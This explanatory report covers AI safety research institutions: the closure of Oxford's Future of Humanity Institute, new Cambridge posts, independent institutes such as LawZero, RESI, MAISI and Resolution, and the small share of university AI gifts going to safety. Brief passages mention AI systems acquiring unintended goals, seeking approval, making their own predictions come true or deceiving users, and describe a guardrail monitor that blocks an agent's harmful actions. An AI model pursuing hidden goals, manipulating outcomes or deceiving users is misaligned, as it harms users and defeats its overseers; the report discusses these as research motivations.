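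The institute let its researchers concentrate on such work by not requiring them to teach and by putting less and less pressure on them to publish in traditional journals. The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, describes how this separated them from the philosophy faculty that hosted them. Philosophers in the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while Bostrom's staff valued ideas that might improve the world. The institute grew larger than the faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

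### How a hiring freeze emptied the institute

Most of the institute's staff had contracts of two or three years. Sandberg defends this policy, saying that firing people is practically impossible at Oxford, so short contracts let the institute take a chance on unusual candidates and part with those who did not fit. The institute offered perhaps 30 percent of its hires a longer stay.

That policy made the institute very vulnerable when the faculty stopped it from hiring. If 40 people have three-year contracts, about 13 contracts end each year. At the usual rate of extension, nine of those people leave, so the institute would have to hire nine others just to stay the same size. Without any hiring, the number left after three years would be

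40 − 3 × (40 / 3) × 0.7 = 12.

A department of 40 professors who each stay for 30 years would lose only four people in the same period.

The institute's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left in 2021 and became an independent organization, the Centre for the Governance of AI. By June 2022 the institute had shrunk to its 2017 headcount. Ough reports that the faculty occasionally allowed exceptions to the freeze after negotiation. In 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended another $3.1 million, to be paid through the university, for the institute's program for young researchers.

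The freeze also kept the institute from using money it had or was offered. According to Sandberg, much of the 2018 grant remained unspent. Open Philanthropy had committed about $12.3 million of it (roughly £9.4 million at $1.30 to the pound) and made the rest conditional on successful hiring, which the freeze prevented. A donor also offered to fund the expansion of a COVID-19 forecasting project led by Jan Kulveit, one of the institute's researchers, but the project needed outside software engineers, and the university found the grant too difficult to accept.

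Bostrom's staff looked for ways to save the institute. They discussed hiring a chief executive to take over its management, joining one of Oxford's colleges, and leaving the university. They also talked with the Faculty of Physics about a transfer. None of these plans succeeded, partly because many of the staff wanted to stay at Oxford. Some suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the transfer, but they don't seem to have produced any evidence.

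In March 2024 a university IT worker told Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, that the institute was closing and that he would have to return his computer. The institute released its closing statement on April 16.

### The dispute over the causes

Sandberg mainly blames "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". An administrator needed 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the university and the funder had approved it. But he also admits that the institute did not work hard enough at its relationship with the faculty, made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of the university, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew.

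Other former staff disagree about how to divide the blame, and some argued about it on the Effective Altruism Forum in the comments on a post by Pablo (2024), *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. Carrick Flynn, the administrator who dealt with the 308 emails, wrote that the institute died "because Oxford killed it". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked there for four years, thought Bostrom's poor management of the relationship with Oxford was probably the biggest cause.

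Ough's reporting supports some of the criticism of Bostrom. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led the program for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter praising Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticizing his management. He thought Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university. The university complained of many small offenses, such as traveling without risk assessments. Once the institute bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bill. These offenses were petty, but they might have made faculty administrators reluctant to do the institute any favors.

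Oxford has said very little about the closure. In a statement printed in the Oxford Times, the university said that it regularly considered the best structures for its research and had decided to close the institute "after such consideration". It recognized the institute's contribution and expected researchers elsewhere at Oxford to continue the work. Bostrom gave Ough a more specific reason, which Oxford has not contradicted. He said the university had told him that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute.

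This reason is plausible. A small philosophy faculty was probably not equipped to run a multimillion-pound research program, and 308 emails could reflect an overworked office as easily as a hostile one. But Open Philanthropy recommended $400,000, through an outside charity, for the institute's administrative and operating expenses, so some money for administration was available. Moving the institute to another department would also have relieved the philosophers of the work. If the faculty's capacity had been the only problem, one of the rescue plans should have had a better chance.

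Press reports gave more attention to controversy. In *‘Eugenics on steroids’*, an article for *The Guardian*, Anthony (2024) wrote of the institute's "toxic and contested legacy". The headline phrase came from Émile Torres, a philosopher and prominent critic of longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future should be a key moral priority. Oxford's student newspaper, *Cherwell*, used the same phrase in *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*. The article also mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who had been a leading supporter of effective altruism.

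The most damaging controversy for Bostrom himself was over a 1996 email in which he used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. In January 2023 he learned that someone was about to publish the email, so he published it himself with an apology. The university suspended him and investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere.

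This controversy cannot have been the original cause, because the hiring freeze began in 2020, about two years before FTX collapsed and Bostrom's email became public. The university also told Bostrom that the email had nothing to do with the closure. The affair could still have hurt the institute. During his suspension Bostrom could not contact his colleagues, and the university refused to discuss the institute's future with them because it considered that the director's business. The institute therefore lost about seven months in which it might have negotiated, and the university decided not to renew the contracts soon afterward.

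The institute most likely closed because it and the faculty had stopped trusting each other, and the faculty could end the arrangement simply by letting contracts run out. It is much harder to divide the blame between them, because nearly all the detailed testimony comes from the institute's former staff. Several of them said that relations worsened after Chris Timpson became chair of the faculty in 2018. Timpson declined to comment to Ough, and the faculty does not appear to have explained publicly why it imposed the freeze. It is also unclear what happened to the unspent money, or whether the faculty or someone higher up in the university made the final decision.

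### Cambridge's institute and its new faculty

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opened at Cambridge in 2012, with Ó hÉigeartaigh as its founding executive director. On November 21, 2023, a few months before the Oxford institute closed, Cambridge launched the Institute for Technology and Humanity, according to the University of Cambridge's *Stephen Cave*. The new institute brought the center together with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies the ethics and social effects of AI, and the Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence.

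The Institute for Technology and Humanity later announced that six new faculty members had joined and would teach that academic year. The announcement is undated but very likely from fall 2025, because the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence had advertised two matching posts starting September 1, 2025, including an *Assistant Professorship in Social Science of AI*.

| Assistant professor | Center | Subject | Connection to AI safety | Initial funding |
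|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umang Bhatt | Human-Inspired AI | AI that is transparent, fair and accountable | Fairly close | Not published |
| Alexandru Marcoci | Existential Risk | AI's effects on social and democratic institutions | Partial | Apparently 4 years |
| Lucius Caviola | Future of Intelligence | AI's effects on society; moral psychology | Partial | Not published |
| Charlotte Hammer | Existential Risk | Infectious disease and health security | None | Apparently 4 years |
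| Dorian Peters | Future of Intelligence | Ethical design for health and learning | Slight | Not published |
| Ariel Goldstein | Human-Inspired AI | Human consciousness and unconscious thought | Slight | Not published |

None of the six works mainly on alignment or on keeping control of advanced AI. Bhatt's subject is the closest, because faults are easier to find in a transparent system before they cause harm. Marcoci's work covers some of the harm AI could do to a democracy. Caviola has studied how people judge human extinction and how they might react to AI systems that seem to have feelings. This research could help governments prepare for advanced AI, but it doesn't make the systems safer.

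### Four years to prove a course

In fall 2024 Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2024) advertised two assistant professorships with funding for four years "in the first instance", so the title of assistant professor there doesn't guarantee a path to a permanent job. The hires would design and lead a new one-year master's degree, the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience. Hammer and Marcoci almost certainly hold these posts, since both work at the center and have the degree's name in their titles.

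Cambridge will review the two posts after three years, which should be in 2028, and intends to make them permanent if the degree proves sustainable. The title changes to associate professor after probation, but this does not make the post permanent.

Cambridge did not say what would count as sustainable. Student numbers will presumably matter, because fees can pay for salaries every year without a new grant. The advertised salary went up to £57,696, or about £75,000 with an allowance of 30 percent for pension and other employer costs. If the institute kept £12,000 of each student's fee, the number of students needed to cover both posts would be

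2 × £75,000 / £12,000 = 12.5,

so 13 students a year. The true number may be quite different, since Cambridge has not published how much of the fee the institute keeps, and the course has other costs.

The early signs are fairly good, though Cambridge is adding teachers without yet making a permanent commitment. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience* describes the degree as "popular" and advertises a third post, with applications due in February 2026 and initial funding for only three years. The center also advertised for a teaching associate on a fixed-term contract, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Teaching Associate (Fixed Term)*.

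It is not clear who pays for the six professors. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, funds the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, according to the University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant in AI Policy and Design Practice (Part Time, Fixed Term)* (2025), but Cambridge has not said whether this money covers Caviola and Peters. In spring 2026 Cambridge advertised for a researcher to work under Marcoci on the Evidence Exchange, a program to help civil servants find and use academic research. The British government's research funding agency pays for it, according to the University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026), and the researcher's contract would run to July 2029. Neither source of funding is a separate budget for AI safety.

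The degree will also affect the professors' work. The center warned applicants that they would first concentrate on designing the curriculum, with some opportunity for research. The degree covers AI along with nuclear risk, pandemics and disasters. If students are more interested in pandemics, Cambridge could make the posts permanent and still get little AI safety research from the professors.

Cambridge does not seem to have reorganized the institute since its launch. In August 2026 its home page still listed all three centers. By May 2026 the institute had two co-directors, Stephen Cave of the Future of Intelligence center and Anna Korhonen of the Human-Inspired AI center, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff*. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk may have changed leaders, because its job advertisements listed Matthew Connelly as the contact in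 2024 and Sonja Amadae in 2026.

### What a host gains from keeping a center

A center with students and permanent teachers is hard to close for the same reasons as a department, and the university would also lose the fees of future students. A skeptical university has few such reasons to keep a center staffed by researchers on short contracts. It can let the contracts expire, and the staff will be gone in two or three years.

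Cambridge's arrangement has another advantage over Oxford's. The new institute is the department that employs the professors, so the center does not have to convince a philosophy faculty to hire an epidemiologist. At Oxford, Sandberg says, it was nearly impossible to hire senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty. That was a serious obstacle for an institute that studied both AI and pandemics.

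Teaching cannot be the whole explanation, though. The Future of Humanity Institute lasted 15 years without any teaching duties before the freeze began. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk lasted about 13 years before its full-time degree was due to open, probably with few permanent posts. Both depended on hosts willing to keep them. At Oxford the hosts changed their minds, and the institute had no students or permanent staff to make closing it harder.

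Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics once shared offices with Bostrom's institute and worked on some of the same questions, but it has survived. Oxford has turned it into the Uehiro Oxford Institute, whose leaders hold university professorships, according to the University of Oxford's *New Interim Director for Uehiro Oxford Institute*. Its survival fits the idea that permanent posts protect a center, and also shows that Oxford's philosophers did not oppose every institute with unusual interests.

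The closure of the Global Priorities Institute is harder to explain. It opened at Oxford in 2018 to study how to do the most good, and it behaved much more like an ordinary academic unit than Bostrom's institute did. Its researchers published in leading philosophy and economics journals, and its training program for economists sent people to Stanford, Chicago and MIT. In November 2024, Ough cited it as a comparable institute that had survived the faculty's bureaucracy. The institute says it closed at the end of July 2025 but gave no reason.

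A strong publication record is therefore not enough to keep a center open, and good relations with the host university may not be either. The Global Priorities Institute may have lost its money, its leaders or the faculty's support, but nothing public shows which. It does not appear to have had its own degree course, so in that respect it was as exposed to closure as Bostrom's institute.

Some of its people have found posts elsewhere. Caviola went to Cambridge, and Christian Tarsney is now at Austin, where he belongs to AHOI. When an institute closes, researchers who are likely to get another job may face little more than a move, but the field loses a place where younger people can train. The Future of Humanity Institute had given promising newcomers two years to find their own subject, which few other places offered in 2018.

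Short contracts also make it harder to recruit senior academics, even when the host university isn't hostile. Richard Chappell, a philosopher, pointed out on the Effective Altruism Forum that people with families and tenured jobs will seldom leave those jobs for a two-year post. A center that offers only such posts will be short of senior academics who know how a university works and can defend the center in a faculty meeting, and Bostrom's institute would have benefited from several of them.

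## Researchers who founded institutes outside the university

In 2025 and 2026, several prominent academics set up AI safety organizations outside their universities. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal. Shafi Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Kalai founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Jacob Tsimerman co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) in the San Francisco Bay Area. Bengio is still a professor, and Tsimerman appears to be on leave from his university. All three organizations compete for recruits with Resolution, a nonprofit with a grant of up to $160 million, about 97 times the size of Aaronson's grant at Austin.

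### LawZero and its honest predictor

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025. It grew out of Mila, the Quebec AI institute he had founded, and many of its researchers have ties there, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero started with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Its backers included Schmidt Sciences and the Future of Life Institute. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports the starting sum as $40 million, which is most likely the same amount in Canadian dollars.

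LawZero is building Scientist AI, a system that would only estimate how likely things are. Bengio's team argues that today's training, first on human writing and then on users' approval, can produce a system with goals nobody gave it, because it may copy human drives or learn to seek approval. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes two design choices meant to keep Scientist AI honest.

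The first is to separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true". If a thousand web pages call a pill a cure for cancer, the system should try to explain why people wrote those pages, perhaps because the writers sell the pill. The second is to reward the system during training only for how well its hypotheses explain the data, and never for what happens after people read its answers. A system rewarded for what happens afterward might learn to make its own predictions come true, since a forecast of a bank run, for instance, can start one.

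The team argues mathematically that such a system could cause serious harm only by being dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers, and that nothing in its training pushes it to do so. Under the stated conditions, the chance of such coordinated dishonesty is extremely small. The argument concerns hidden aims in the predictor itself, so it does not rule out a person using honest predictions for a terrible purpose. A real neural network also may not meet the conditions. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

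The first use would be as a guardrail. Scientist AI would estimate the chance that another system's next action will cause harm, and block the action if the chance is above a threshold. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions a day and the threshold is one in 10,000. If every action were just under the threshold and the estimates were accurate, the guardrail would still let through about

100,000 × 0.0001 = 10 harmful actions a day.

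For severe harms, the threshold would have to be far lower, and the system would have to estimate very small risks accurately. Bengio has said that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. That means training it at a scale similar to that of the leading commercial models, which no university department can afford.

In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million (LawZero 2026), about seven times its initial funding and three times the gift that founded Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute. Canada is giving C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. LawZero will hire more researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada.

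LawZero said at its launch that it was a nonprofit partly so that it would be insulated from market and government pressures. The new funding weakens that reason, because two governments may now supply most of its budget. Their ministers have spoken of sovereign AI, jobs and helping industries compete. The governments may not interfere with the research, but a later government could lose interest in a project that its predecessor presented as industrial policy.

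Bengio is still a full professor of computer science at the University of Montreal and holds a research chair through CIFAR, according to LawZero's *Yoshua Bengio*. He decided in 2023 to spend the rest of his career on reducing catastrophic AI risks, so the university now has a professor working on AI safety, though his main project is outside the university.

### A cryptographers' institute

RESI wants to do for AI safety what modern cryptography did for secret codes. For a long time people invented a code, waited for someone to break it, and patched it. The change came when researchers defined security precisely and designed methods that met the definition under explicit mathematical assumptions. Goldwasser and Silvio Micali produced one of the most important definitions in the 1980s. An attacker chooses two messages and receives an encrypted copy of one of them, picked at random. The code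 is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can tell which message it is with a probability above

1/2 + ε,

where ε is negligibly small. The attacker can do hardly better than toss a coin.

RESI plans to look for definitions of this kind for advanced AI, for mechanisms that satisfy them, and for proofs that some forms of safety are impossible. It also wants to know whether guarantees survive when people combine several systems. They can fail in simple ways. If each of 1,000 parts has a 0.1 percent chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is

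1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

Two agents can also be safe separately and dangerous together, if each does half of a harmful task and neither half looks harmful.

The objection to Aaronson's comparison with cryptography also applies here, since nobody designs the inside of a trained network. RESI partly answers it by aiming to design new systems to be safe from the start. But it would have to persuade developers to build them, and it expects to succeed only if the designs are useful as well as safe.

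RESI seems to be very new. Kalai was still a research scientist at OpenAI in April 2025, according to SCAI's *Adam Kalai* (2025), and he left its safety systems team to start the institute. RESI has not yet chosen the topics or leaders of its working groups. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan have long been professors at MIT, which is in the same city as RESI, so they could run the institute without giving up those jobs. RESI's total budget is unclear. It takes donations through its host, the Edward Charles Foundation, according to *Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI)* on the donation site Every.org.

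### A semester for mathematicians

Tsimerman won the Fields Medal in July 2026. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reported that he then announced he would leave Toronto to work on safety at OpenAI, because he thought a machine learning lab was the best place for that work. Jackson's *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* reported that Tsimerman instead started MAISI in September with Andrew Critch of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. The institute still plans to work with OpenAI and other developers.

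He probably hasn't resigned from Toronto. He took a leave, according to *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026), and Jackson still called him a Toronto professor in November.

MAISI will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the Bay Area for a semester to learn from the people who build and study advanced models. The first semester begins in January 2027. One of Tsimerman's questions is how to use the numbers inside a neural network to determine what it has learned and how it makes decisions. The institute will hold seminars and form working groups, much like a university mathematics department, but it is not part of a university.

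Coefficient Giving provided the first $10 million. If a visiting professor costs $100,000 a semester, including salary, housing and travel, 30 of them would cost $3 million, and the grant would pay for three semesters with $1 million left for permanent staff. Jackson reported that MAISI is already looking for more funders.

The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute, at the University of Sydney, ran something similar, a six-week program on the mathematics of AI safety in November and December 2025, according to its *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*. Six weeks is enough to learn the open problems, but a full semester gives a mathematician a better chance of making progress on one.

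### Resolution's $160 million

Geoffrey Irving and his colleagues founded Resolution, first named Sequent, in June 2026 and announced its $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving the following month, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands 160M commitment* (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* confirms that the base grant is $108 million and that a further $52 million depends on how well the organization hires and how much computing it needs. The base alone is about 65 times Aaronson's grant.

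The founders come from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, which had run the Alignment Project, and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to alignment. One of them, Daniel Murfet, had earlier left a tenured post in pure mathematics to work at Timaeus.

Resolution's researchers want reasons to be confident that a system that behaves well in tests will also do so in situations nobody can control. One approach is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a weaker judge can see which is right. The researchers hope to prove that, with enough data and training time, the chance of unsafe behavior under such a method falls below a tolerable limit. They don't expect to prove this for real neural networks, so they will make assumptions about training and test how closely real training can match them. They will also use AI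 systems to do much of the research. They acknowledge that all of their approaches could fail.

Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Suppose it has 60 and the base grant lasts three years. Then it can spend

$108,000,000 / (60 × 3) = $600,000 per person a year,

including computing. That is slightly more than Aaronson's whole group has.

Resolution is the largest example of a wider change in what its funder, Coefficient Giving, supports. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its other large grantees include Redwood Research, which works on controlling untrustworthy AI systems, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

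| Recipient | Coefficient Giving's grant | Term | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHOI, Austin | $0.885 million (probable) | 2 years | $0.44 million |
| Aaronson's group, Austin | $1.65 million | 3 years | $0.55 million |
| MAISI | $10 million (initial) | Not stated | |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | 3 years | $23 million |
| Redwood Research | More than $70 million | 2 years | More than $35 million |
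| Resolution | $108 million, plus $52 million conditional | Not stated | |

Coefficient Giving chose the nonprofit examples to show its ambition, and it may have made large university grants that it did not mention. But it also encourages grantees to ask for higher salaries and more computing power, and an independent organization can spend much more freely on both than a university can, because universities have pay scales and shared machines.

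### What founders gain by leaving

These founders all argue that they can work faster outside the university. Resolution argues that researchers who share a building can exchange ideas more often. If superintelligence arrives in three years, separate groups that share ideas every six months have time for six exchanges, while people in one building who talk every week have about 150. MAISI will publish lecture notes and blog posts when peer review would take too long, and Tsimerman says the institute would be "thrilled to be scooped", according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*.

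Peer review is a weak reason to leave a university, however. Professors can also post a paper online the day they finish it, and most computer scientists do. Review delays credit, which matters little to a Fields medalist but a great deal to a student who needs publications to get a job. RESI, which also wants its people to share ideas early, promises to support the credit and careers of its junior researchers.

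Review is also especially useful for the work these institutes plan. Software can check that each step of a proof follows from the last, but not whether the definition of safety the proof starts from covers the harm people fear. Resolution itself says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. A reviewer who doesn't share the founders' assumptions is more likely to spot a bad definition than a colleague at the same institute. The institutes could pay such reviewers to read their work before anyone relies on it, which would take little time.

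Salaries are a stronger reason. Resolution pays well above academic and nonprofit norms, though it won't match the shares that AI companies give their staff. Giving up tenure is still a financial risk. Suppose a professor earning $200,000 moves to an institute that pays $400,000 for three years and then runs out of money. The professor earns an additional $600,000, but three years without work would cancel that gain. A professor on leave can return to the old job, so universities are in effect insuring some of the founders against failure, but not the younger people the founders hire. Murfet took a risk that Bengio and Tsimerman have so far avoided.

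Computing is LawZero's best reason for working outside a university, because its plan requires a very large model. Resolution doesn't plan large training runs, but it needs access to other developers' most advanced models. It expects developers to share them only with organizations that have invested heavily in security, and one large organization can spread that cost over many projects. A university would find it difficult to provide this security because its buildings are open and its visitors change every term. However, developers can withdraw access after granting it.

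Overhead matters less than one might expect. At Austin's normal rate, a university could take about $60 million of a $160 million grant, but under Coefficient Giving's 10 percent limit it would take only $14.5 million. An independent institute saves that money but must pay for its own offices, payroll and lawyers. RESI's host foundation probably also charges a fee, as such hosts usually do.

Quick decisions are harder for a university to offer. Coefficient Giving approved MAISI's grant 12 days after the first conversation and confirmed Resolution's in six weeks. At Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute had money for new staff but could not get permission to hire them. That case gives founders good reason to want to hire and pay staff themselves.

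Universities and outside institutes are more evenly matched on independence. Resolution chose not to join an AI company partly because it thinks it could warn the public more loudly from outside if it found that alignment was failing. A tenured professor can also give such a warning, and can criticize the people who fund safety research more easily than the staff of an institute with only one funder. Resolution has a single funder for now, as MAISI did at its start.

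The clearest advantage of universities is that they train people. Resolution does not currently plan to hire researchers who still need a lot of mentoring. It acknowledges that it may reduce opportunities for young people, since the experienced researchers it recruits might otherwise have supervised them, and it has asked for ideas on how the field could create posts for them. How much this matters depends largely on how soon superintelligence arrives. If it comes in three years, a doctoral student who starts now will still be writing a thesis. If it takes 15, the field will need the people who were students in 2026, and an organization that trained nobody will have hired researchers trained by others without helping to replace them.

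### Drain or extension

The leaders of two university groups left for existing organizations instead of founding institutes. Samuel Bowman, who led an alignment group at New York University, went to Anthropic. David Krueger, who led one at Cambridge, left in 2024 for the University of Montreal. Krueger can still supervise doctoral students, so his move was a greater loss to Cambridge than to the field. Researchers at companies can hire recent graduates and advise students informally, but they normally can't admit doctoral students.

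The students who were in a group when its leader left are a better guide to what the university lost than the group's name. People knew Krueger's group by his name, so the name made sense only where he was. The main questions are who supervised the students afterward, whether they finished, and whether they kept working on safety, followed by whether the university hired another safety researcher.

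The same records could settle the question for the new institutes. If a professor on leave for three years would have taken one safety student a year, the university loses three safety students. If the institute supports four students elsewhere who would otherwise have worked on something else, the field still gains one overall. Joint papers are weaker evidence, because researchers who already worked together may just add a second affiliation.

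So far, LawZero looks more like an extension of the university than a drain on it. Bengio kept his professorship, and LawZero lists people with posts at Toronto, Montreal, Stanford and Berkeley, although some of them may only be advisers. The case would be stronger if doctoral students at Mila could use its Canadian computers. Resolution is closer to a drain, since it wants experienced researchers full time and leaves their training to others. However, part of its base grant is for outside research, and it could use that money to pay for postdocs at universities.

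MAISI will be the easiest to judge, because its visitors are meant to return to their departments. If six of the first 30 keep working on AI safety, and each takes one student in the subject every two years, they will have trained or begun training 30 students within a decade. If nearly all of them return to number theory, Toronto's loan of its best-known mathematician will have achieved little. The first visitors should be back in their departments by the fall of 2027, and the students they accept the following year will provide the first good evidence of MAISI's effect.

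## How much of the university AI boom is safety research

Very little of the money in the largest recent university AI gifts is for safety research. In August 2026, the news site Observer listed nine major gifts, together worth about $1.4 billion, and only the $30 million to Binghamton clearly pays for it. Most of the rest is for people who will use AI in fields such as medicine and business, or teach students about its effects on society. Safety researchers get most of their money in other ways, mainly through term grants. The available counts of those researchers are of little help in working out how many are at universities.

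### Nine gifts and a rule for sorting them

Gifts are classified here by each university's own announcement. A gift counts as funding safety research if the university said the money would pay for work on preventing serious harm from AI systems, and as "general terms" if the university mentioned ethics, responsibility, trust or safeguards without promising such research. The remaining gifts are "neither".

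| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Main purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and Susan Dell | UT Austin | $750 million | Hospital, research campus, supercomputing, scholarships, housing | Neither |
| Mark and Mary Stevens | University of Southern California (USC) | $200 million | AI researchers in many fields | General terms |
| Jensen and Lori Huang | Universities and other nonprofit institutes | $108 million in computing time | Science and AI research | Neither |
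| Catalyst Collective | University of Wisconsin–Madison | $100 million | College of computing and AI | General terms |
| Sanford and Joan Weill | Stanford and UC San Francisco | $100 million | Cancer research | Neither |
| Reed Hastings | Bowdoin College | $50 million | Ten professors, and teaching about AI and society | General terms |
| Joe and Rika Mansueto | University of Chicago | $50 million | Scholars who use AI in their fields | General terms |
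| Arnie and Lauren Bellini | University of South Florida | $40 million | College of AI and cybersecurity | General terms |
| Tom Secunda and others | Binghamton University | $30 million | AI safety center | Safety research |

The count is one gift for safety research, five in general terms and three that are neither. By value, safety research gets

$30 million / $1,428 million = 2.1 percent.

The general group has about 31 percent and the last group 67 percent. The Dells' gift makes up more than half of the total, and most of the gift has little to do with AI research. Without the gift, the safety share rises to 4.4 percent.

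The row for the Huangs' gift is based on a Reuters report by Cherney, because no university appears to have announced the gift. The couple's foundation is buying computing time from CoreWeave, a cloud company in which Nvidia has invested $2 billion, and donating it for science and AI research. Some of the recipients may study AI safety, but the foundation does not appear to have named them.

The University of South Florida is the borderline case. In *Historic $40M gift establishes Bellini College of Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity and Computing*, it promised research on AI-driven cybersecurity and training for people who will defend against attacks that use AI. Such defense does prevent harm from the misuse of AI, but the college would mostly train a cybersecurity workforce, and the announcement had only one line on ethical AI and responsible governance. A generous count could include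 this gift in full, and Wisconsin's too, since that university wants to examine trust and fairness in AI. The safety share would then be $170 million, or about 12 percent.

The word "safe" in a project's description doesn't reliably indicate AI safety research. UCSF (2025) expects a project in its new cancer hub to use AI and cell engineering to "safely and precisely destroy" solid tumors. That would make a cancer treatment safer, but not AI systems.

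The 2 percent figure describes what very rich donors give universities for AI, and safety's share of all university AI funding could be quite different. Observer chose nine prominent American gifts, not a random sample, and university announcements are publicity. A professor whom Wisconsin hires for general AI research may turn out to work on alignment. Wisconsin's earlier work on recognizing unfamiliar data is also safety research, but its funding came through NSF's safety program, not from a gift on the list. The list also leaves out term grants such as the Alignment Project's first round, which was worth about $36 million, more than Binghamton's gift.

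The contrast is sharpest at UT Austin. The Dells' gift will help create a medical center that opens in 2030 and uses AI in prevention, diagnosis and treatment, according to UT Austin (2026). The gift is almost 300 times the combined grants to Aaronson's group and AHOI. Some of it will go to the university's supercomputing center, which safety researchers at the university might also use.

### The $200 million at Southern California

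USC (2026) announced on May 5, 2026 that Mark Stevens and his wife had given $200 million to recruit AI researchers and speed up the use of AI across the university. Stevens is a venture capitalist who invested early in Google and Nvidia, a member of Nvidia's board and a USC trustee. In return for the gift, USC renamed its School of Advanced Computing, set up within the engineering school two years earlier, the USC Mark and Mary Stevens School of Computing and Artificial Intelligence.

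USC's president, Beong-Soo Kim, said in the Los Angeles Times' *A historic $200-million USC gift from Nvidia board member* that he hoped to hire scholars who could use AI to advance work in medicine, cybersecurity, national security, business and entertainment, as well as people who develop AI. He did not disclose how many hires the gift would pay for.

USC has not said whether the gift is an endowment. If it endowed the whole sum at a payout rate of 4.5 percent, it would have

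$200,000,000 × 0.045 = $9 million a year.

The $200 million gift to USC could permanently support 20 research groups, each with a senior professor and a few doctoral students, at $450,000 a year per group. One permanent safety group would use $10 million, or 5 percent of the gift. USC could therefore start serious safety research with little effect on its other plans, but it has not announced any intention to do so.

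The gift belongs in the general group because the donor and the president both spoke about risk. Stevens told the newspaper that AI could be very destructive in the wrong hands and that universities should understand "the guardrails and the safeguards". Kim wanted USC to be the most thoughtful university in using AI ethically. In its announcement, USC mentioned its Institute on Ethics and Trust in Computing, where philosophers, computer scientists, journalists and doctors discuss the responsible use of AI, but did not promise it any of the money. USC said the gift would expand the neuroimaging institute that already bears the Stevenses' name, where researchers use AI to study brain scans.

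Even the doubts on campus were about education rather than AI safety. Sanjay Mahdav, who teaches applied computing at USC, told the Los Angeles Times that his students increasingly used tools like ChatGPT to avoid thinking critically. He wanted professors to keep the right to decide how their own classes use AI. His worry is reasonable, but a university could resolve it without learning whether an AI agent will follow its instructions.

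### Chicago's 20 scholars

The University of Chicago hopes the $50 million gift from Joe Mansueto, who founded the financial research company Morningstar, and his wife, Rika, a university trustee, will encourage other donors to join a fundraising drive for 20 scholars, with a goal of nearly $200 million. That comes to about $10 million each, enough to endow a senior professor and a few doctoral students, although the university also wants to spend some of the money on AI research and teaching more broadly. At that rate, the Mansuetos' gift alone would endow only five professorships, so the program could end up much smaller than announced if the drive stalls.

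Chicago wants to use the money to "recruit, retain, and support" these scholars. Retaining a professor may prevent a loss, but it doesn't add to the faculty. If half of the 20 already work at Chicago, the university will gain ten people, and the other ten will get new titles. Outsiders will need the names to distinguish new hires from existing faculty.

The scholars will be leaders in using AI or computational methods in their own disciplines, which may range from medicine to law or the arts. Some will also hold posts in computer science, mathematics or statistics. A historian who uses a language model to read thousands of old letters would fit this description well. A computer scientist who studies why language models deceive their users might qualify, but only if the selection committee read the description broadly.

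The university expects its scholars to consider human judgment and responsibility alongside technical questions. Its existing AI program also supports about a dozen teaching projects, some of which limit the use of AI. This is a thoughtful approach to AI on campus, but it doesn't commit anyone to studying how AI systems fail or how to control them.

### Permanent posts in other subjects

Several of these gifts do well on the tests of durability that safety centers tend to fail. At Wisconsin, the new college opened on July 1, 2026, and will hire 50 professors. Donors gave $100 million, and UW–Madison will add more than $50 million a year of its own. The university's annual funding makes the posts likely to last, because 50 professors at $450,000 each would cost $22.5 million a year and use up the gift in less than four and a half years.

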